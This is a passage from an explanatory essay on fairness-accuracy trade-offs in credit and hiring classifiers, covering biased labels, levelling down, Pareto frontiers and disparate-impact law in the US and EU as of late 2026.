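(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

If group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both conditions hold unless the bias removes or mislabels every positive example. If the first condition fails, the constrained classifier rejects everyone, and if the second fails, it approves everyone.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The best rule for the real population must approve the same share of each group and make random errors at the same rate in each, which implies that the true base rates are equal. Group A's data must be unbiased, and the bias in group B's data must affect all true positives equally, whatever their other features. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other populations and model classes, but still requires the most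 accurate classifier in the class to be fair and robust.

A developer who knows how the data are biased could reweight them instead. Blum and Stangl prove that giving more weight to group B's positive examples works when the data have only missing examples or only wrong labels, but can fail when they have both. *How to be fair?* (2024), which re-examined the simulations by Wick and colleagues, found that a related reweighing method corrected selection bias but not label bias.

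### Can ideal data settle the question?

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) attribute the problem to the features rather than the labels. They assume the recorded outcomes are correct but the features separate qualified from unqualified people less clearly in a disadvantaged group.

In one example, exam scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Qualified people average 4 in both groups, while unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the other. Half of each group is qualified. The pass mark that minimises errors is 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other. At these marks, 2.3% of qualified people in the privileged group fail, compared with 6.7% in the other group. Lowering the second group's pass mark to 2 equalises the failure rates for qualified people, but more unqualified people pass, so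 that group's overall error rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

Dutta and colleagues prove that there are always "ideal" distributions for which the fair rule is also the most accurate. In this example, unqualified people in the disadvantaged group would score 0 on average instead of 1. A pass mark of 2 would then be best for both groups, with an error of 2.3%.

The theorem doesn't show that the real population resembles the ideal one. The proof constructs distributions to suit the fair rule, and Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that other distributions could also meet their conditions. They suggest choosing ideal data as close as possible to the observed data, but that closeness isn't evidence that the ideal data describes the real population.

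Their advice on collecting more information is easier to apply. A new feature makes a group's outcomes easier to predict if and only if it contains information about them that the existing features lack. In the exam example, suppose that within the disadvantaged group, a second, independent test averages 2 for qualified people and 1 for unqualified people. The lowest possible error for that group then falls from 6.7% to 5.7%. A lender or employer can check for such an improvement without deciding what an ideal world would look like.

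### True labels are rare

The argument from biased labels is hard to test because developers seldom have better labels to compare with, and would usually train on them if they did. Wick and colleagues accept that their conclusions don't apply where groups really differ, and leave practitioners to judge whether the paper's assumptions are reasonable. Blum and Stangl point to offences that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. Arrest records would then be biased labels, and equal true rates would be a plausible assumption. The argument is weaker for an outcome that a bank observes directly, such as repayment of a loan it has made.

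Defrance and colleagues found one real dataset with both biased and less biased labels, covering 856 school students. The biased labels are people's predictions of how each student would do, and the less biased ones are the students' actual results. They trained models on the predictions and evaluated them against the actual results, which let them examine the trade-off without simulating the bias. They note that such datasets are rare and often small, and that even the actual results probably contain some bias.

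## Is a Pareto-efficient classifier a fair one?

If a bank uses a dominated model, some applicants suffer mistakes or unequal treatment that the bank could have avoided without sacrificing any of its goals. People who disagree about how much disparity matters can still agree that the bank shouldn't use such a model, so efficiency is a plausible minimum requirement.

Pareto efficiency is a weak test of fairness. The most accurate model in a class is always on the accuracy-disparity frontier, as long as the developer breaks any tie in favour of the smaller disparity. A bank that ignores fairness and finds the most accurate model therefore has an efficient one, however large the gap in approval rates. An efficient model can also have a larger disparity than an inefficient one. In the first section, candidate P was efficient with a disparity of 0.28, while S dominated T, whose disparity was only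 0.10.

Economists have long known that a Pareto-efficient outcome can be unfair. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen pointed out that an economy can be Pareto efficient while some people live in luxury and others nearly starve, as long as nobody can help the starving without taking something from the rich. He wrote that such a society could still be "perfectly disgusting". Model C in the second section is a milder case, with error rates of 30% for one group and 5% for the other.

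### Levelling down

A Pareto-efficient model can also be the wrong choice if the list of objectives leaves out something important. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, give the example of a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The hospital can lower the threshold for Black patients, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when further false alarms would be unacceptable, the hospital can still close it by raising the threshold for white patients, so that the system misses more of their cancers. Reducing disparity in this way, by making a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else, is called levelling down.

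Pursuing accuracy encourages it. In the earlier example with evenly spread probabilities, the bank could reach parity by moving either both groups' thresholds or only group B's.

| Rule | Thresholds, A and B | Approved, A and B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold | 0.50 and 0.50 | 62.5% and 37.5% | 71.25% |
| Move both | 0.60 and 0.40 | 50% and 50% | 70.00% |
| Move only B's | 0.50 and 0.30 | 62.5% and 62.5% | 68.75% |

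Two small moves reduce accuracy less than one large move, so the second rule dominates the third on accuracy and disparity. This is true even though the second rule takes approvals away from an eighth of group A and the third takes away no one's approval.

Group A's loss counts as levelling down if the bank can lend to everyone who qualifies, because refusing people in group A then helps nobody, but if the bank has a fixed sum to lend, refusing them frees money for group B. The third rule isn't necessarily better for applicants, however, because most of the extra people it approves would default, and a loan that someone can't repay may harm them.

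Mittelstadt and his co-authors ran the introductory example for Fairlearn, a free software package, which applies Agarwal and colleagues' method to the Adult data. The rate for the worse-off group rose and the rate for the better-off group fell under all three fairness measures they tried. They acknowledge that this doesn't show whether the losses were necessary. They propose requiring a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. In the table, a minimum approval rate of 62.5% would lead to choosing the third rule.

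Mittelstadt and colleagues report that Dominik Zietlow and co-authors tested fairness methods for image recognition in 2022 and found that most made true positive rates more equal by lowering the average rate in every group. Zietlow's team also found that none of the published approaches they analysed had used held-out data to measure error rates. Large image models can fit their training data perfectly, which leaves no training errors to equalise. The lower rates may therefore have come from generally worse models rather than from a deliberate exchange of accuracy for fairness.

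Better training wouldn't always prevent this. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2020), Lily Hu and Yiling Chen proved that tightening a limit on disparity in a support vector machine can leave both groups with worse outcomes. Suppose, for example, that a bank has 100 applicants from each group and must use the same cut-off for everyone.

| Credit history | Group A | Group B | Share who would repay |
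|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30 | 20 | 90% |
| Fair | 30 | 10 | 60% |
| Poor | 40 | 70 | 20% |

The most accurate rule approves people with good or fair histories. It makes 43 mistakes on average and approves 60 people in group A and 30 in group B. If a regulator limits the gap in approval rates to 10 percentage points, the most accurate rule within the limit approves only people with good histories. That rule makes 51 mistakes and approves 30 people in group A and 20 in group B. The limit is meant to protect group B, but it reduces the group's approvals by a third. Both rules are on the accuracy-disparity frontier.

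Hu and Chen concluded that always preferring the classifier with less disparity violates a basic principle of welfare economics, which is to prefer an option that is better for everyone.

### Does equality matter if nobody gains?

A defender of Kamani and colleagues' definition can reply that its objectives do not include group welfare, and that a developer who cares how each group fares can add each group's loss as an objective.

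This reply is correct, but levelled-down models can still be efficient if disparity is one of the objectives, as it is on the combined frontier. They are ruled out only when disparity is removed from the objectives, as on the group-error frontier. The developer therefore has to decide whether equality is worth having when nobody gains from it.

Strict egalitarians value equality in itself, and may therefore consider a classifier fairer when it narrows the gap between groups by making both worse off. The usual objection to such levelling down is that they would also have to see something good in abolishing public housing, since nobody would then have more of it than anyone else. Most egalitarians also value welfare, so they can regard levelling down as better in one way but worse overall, or accept a small loss of accuracy for a large reduction in inequality. Liang and colleagues showed that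 a willingness to make this trade-off can justify raising both groups' errors only when the inputs are group-skewed, meaning that predictions are more accurate for the same group whichever group the algorithm is optimized for.

Equality can also have benefits that error rates don't capture. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County, Oregon, was sued over its decision to extend marriage to same-sex couples. The county stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts resolved the matter, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Both governments achieved equality by withdrawing something from everyone, so the measured disparity would be zero in each case, even though Jackson acted to preserve racial separation.

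Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down is rarely justifiable in machine learning, partly because developers don't collect the evidence needed to show indirect benefits. Their conclusion is convincing for cancer screening, where missing one patient's tumour helps no other patient, but much less so for a job shortlist with ten places, where a place denied to one candidate goes to another.

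### Accuracy measured against an unequal past

A. Feder Cooper and Ellen Abrams raised a more basic objection in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021). They argued that researchers who study this trade-off assume, usually without saying so, that accuracy and fairness are inherently opposed and that both can be measured without regard to history. If discrimination shaped the recorded outcomes, a model is "accurate" partly because it reproduces that discrimination. Correcting the injustice then appears as a loss of accuracy on a graph of accuracy against disparity.

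The best answer is that a frontier doesn't presuppose a conflict between accuracy and fairness. When researchers calculate one, they sometimes find almost no conflict, as Rodolfa and colleagues did in four public programmes. They can also change the outcome that defines accuracy, as Auerbach and colleagues did when they judged a hospital's algorithm by patients' illnesses as well as their costs. A developer could also draw the frontier under several assumptions about label bias and check whether the chosen model stays on it.

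This addresses the supposed conflict between accuracy and fairness better than it addresses bias in historical labels. If nobody has better labels or knows how biased the existing ones are, the frontier is biased too. An employer that trains on past hiring decisions should label the accuracy axis "agreement with past managers", because that is what it measures.

### Who should choose the point?

Developers know which models are possible, but this gives them no special authority to decide how many extra mistakes to accept for a smaller gap between groups. In a public programme, officials who answer to voters should decide, in consultation with the people the programme affects. A private lender can reasonably choose within legal limits, but its interests differ from those of its applicants. A mistaken refusal slightly reduces the lender's profit but may keep the applicant from buying a home.

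A frontier can help by showing how many extra mistakes come with each step toward a smaller approval gap. In the first section, moving from P to Q added about 0.15 mistakes per hundred applicants for each percentage point by which the gap narrowed. Moving from Q to S would add about 0.55 per point. An official who picks Q therefore treats a one-point reduction in the gap as worth between 0.15 and 0.55 extra mistakes per hundred applicants. Stating this openly lets others challenge it, or ask whether better credit data would narrow the gap with fewer extra mistakes.

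Officials need more than two numbers per model to make this decision. A smaller gap could mean that one group gained or that the other lost, so they also need each group's approval and error rates. They should also know what kind of rule produces those rates. Wilms and Heitz argue that describing the efficient rules lets people assess the rules' moral implications. In their hospital example, one such rule refused the patients most in need of treatment, which a graph of the frontier would not have shown.

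### Less discriminatory alternatives

Lawyers had an idea similar to dominance before computer scientists applied dominance to classifiers. US law on disparate impact concerns practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes how a case proceeds under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. The worker first shows that a practice has unequal effects. The employer can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business need. To win, the worker must then prove that a less discriminatory alternative could have met that need.

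If L is a model's loss and Δ its disparity, g is a less discriminatory alternative to the employer's model f when

L(g) ≤ L(f) and Δ(g) < Δ(f) − δ

where δ is the size of improvement that the worker wants to establish. If f is efficient, no such g exists among the models under consideration. The reverse isn't quite true. A model with lower loss and the same disparity would dominate f, but it would discriminate just as much.

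Less discriminatory alternatives may be easy to find because many equally accurate models treat groups differently. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) retrained a random forest on up to 100 random resamples of the Adult training data, then chose the version with the smallest approval gap on separate data. As they trained more versions, the chosen version's gap on further test data shrank on average, with no loss of performance. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such alternatives exist in nearly all cases and that businesses should make reasonable efforts to find them. "Nearly all" is a strong claim, but searching takes little compute for small models.

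A worker suing over a large commercial model usually can't retrain it. Cen and colleagues therefore derived a formula for the frontier. A claimant can fit it using as few as seven small models, then extrapolate to the size of the employer's model. The claimant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of its training data. So far they have tested the formula only on synthetic data. The formula measures disparity by average predicted probabilities, which can differ from the gap in actual decisions. Cen and colleagues don't know whether courts would accept such evidence that an alternative exists if the claimant hasn't built one.

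### Where law and dominance differ

One difference is how much accuracy the alternative may lose. Cen and colleagues describe the legal standard as "comparable" performance, while Laufer and colleagues describe an alternative that serves the firm's goals equally well. Suppose the bank uses P. No other candidate dominates it, so the bank would win if an alternative had to be equally accurate. Q makes two more mistakes per hundred than P and has about half the disparity, so a court that accepted comparable performance might rule against the bank.

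Another difference is that a court can't rely on measured results alone. Laufer and colleagues prove that if no two applicants are identical, some rule has perfect accuracy on the data from before a model's launch and zero disparity on the data from afterwards. The rule approves exactly the people who repaid in the old data, and everyone in the new data. No bank would lend this way, so they propose that an alternative should count only if someone can reasonably project that it will be at least as accurate in future and have a significantly smaller disparity.

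Hindsight raises a similar problem. Suppose a firm tests two models that look equally good, picks one, and later data show that the other has less disparity. The new data are a good reason to switch models, but weak evidence that the firm did anything wrong when it chose. Laufer and colleagues leave it to the courts to balance the two purposes of getting firms to use the better model and judging their earlier choices.

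The dominating model may also be illegal. The best possible frontier generally requires group-specific thresholds, but since 1991 Title VII has forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests for different races or sexes. Wilms and Heitz found that a model without access to group membership can come close to such thresholds. They ask whether the law should treat such a model as discriminatory too, and what doing so would mean for the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

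Laufer and colleagues show that deciding whether any less discriminatory alternative exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can solve every large case quickly. Firms may therefore object that the search is too difficult. But Laufer and colleagues also give an efficient method that comes as close as desired to the least discriminatory rule, assuming the firm knows the true probabilities. If the law ignores very small improvements, the objection is much weaker.

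Different base rates limit how accurate a bank can be while approving two groups at the same rate, but that limit can still be high. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay. A perfect rule approves 60 and 40. Refusing 20 of group A's repayers closes the gap and makes 20 mistakes in 200 decisions, which leaves an accuracy of 90%. If a bank with these applicants is less than 90% accurate, different base rates alone can't excuse a gap in its approval rates. However, this calculation assumes that the bank knows who would repay, so it doesn't prove that a real alternative is available.

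### The law in late 2026

The US federal government no longer applies this test to credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Mondaq's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* explains that the bureau's official commentary used to say a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that no less unequal practice could reasonably meet as well. On April 22, 2026, the bureau issued a rule that removed this "effects test" and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule took effect on July 21.

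It follows a 2025 executive order in which President Trump told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact liability (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission ended its own enforcement in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

Courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the Act. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second lawsuit against the rule. Lenders also face state law, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules. The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and the bureau's rule doesn't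 change it. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that this Act allows disparate-impact claims.

Employment is different because Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991. An executive order can change which cases federal agencies pursue, but it can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue and try to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

European Union law puts more of the burden on the defendant. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers employment and services such as credit, a neutral practice that particularly disadvantages an ethnic group is illegal unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to prove that there was none. Levelling down is also harder to justify under EU law. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that US courts have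 repeatedly accepted it, but that its status in the EU is more complicated because EU law aims at more than identical treatment.

Under EU law, even an efficient practice can be illegal. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about a Bulgarian electricity company that had mounted its meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district to prevent tampering. The court held that even if no other measure would work as well, judges must ask whether the harm to residents is out of proportion to the company's aim.
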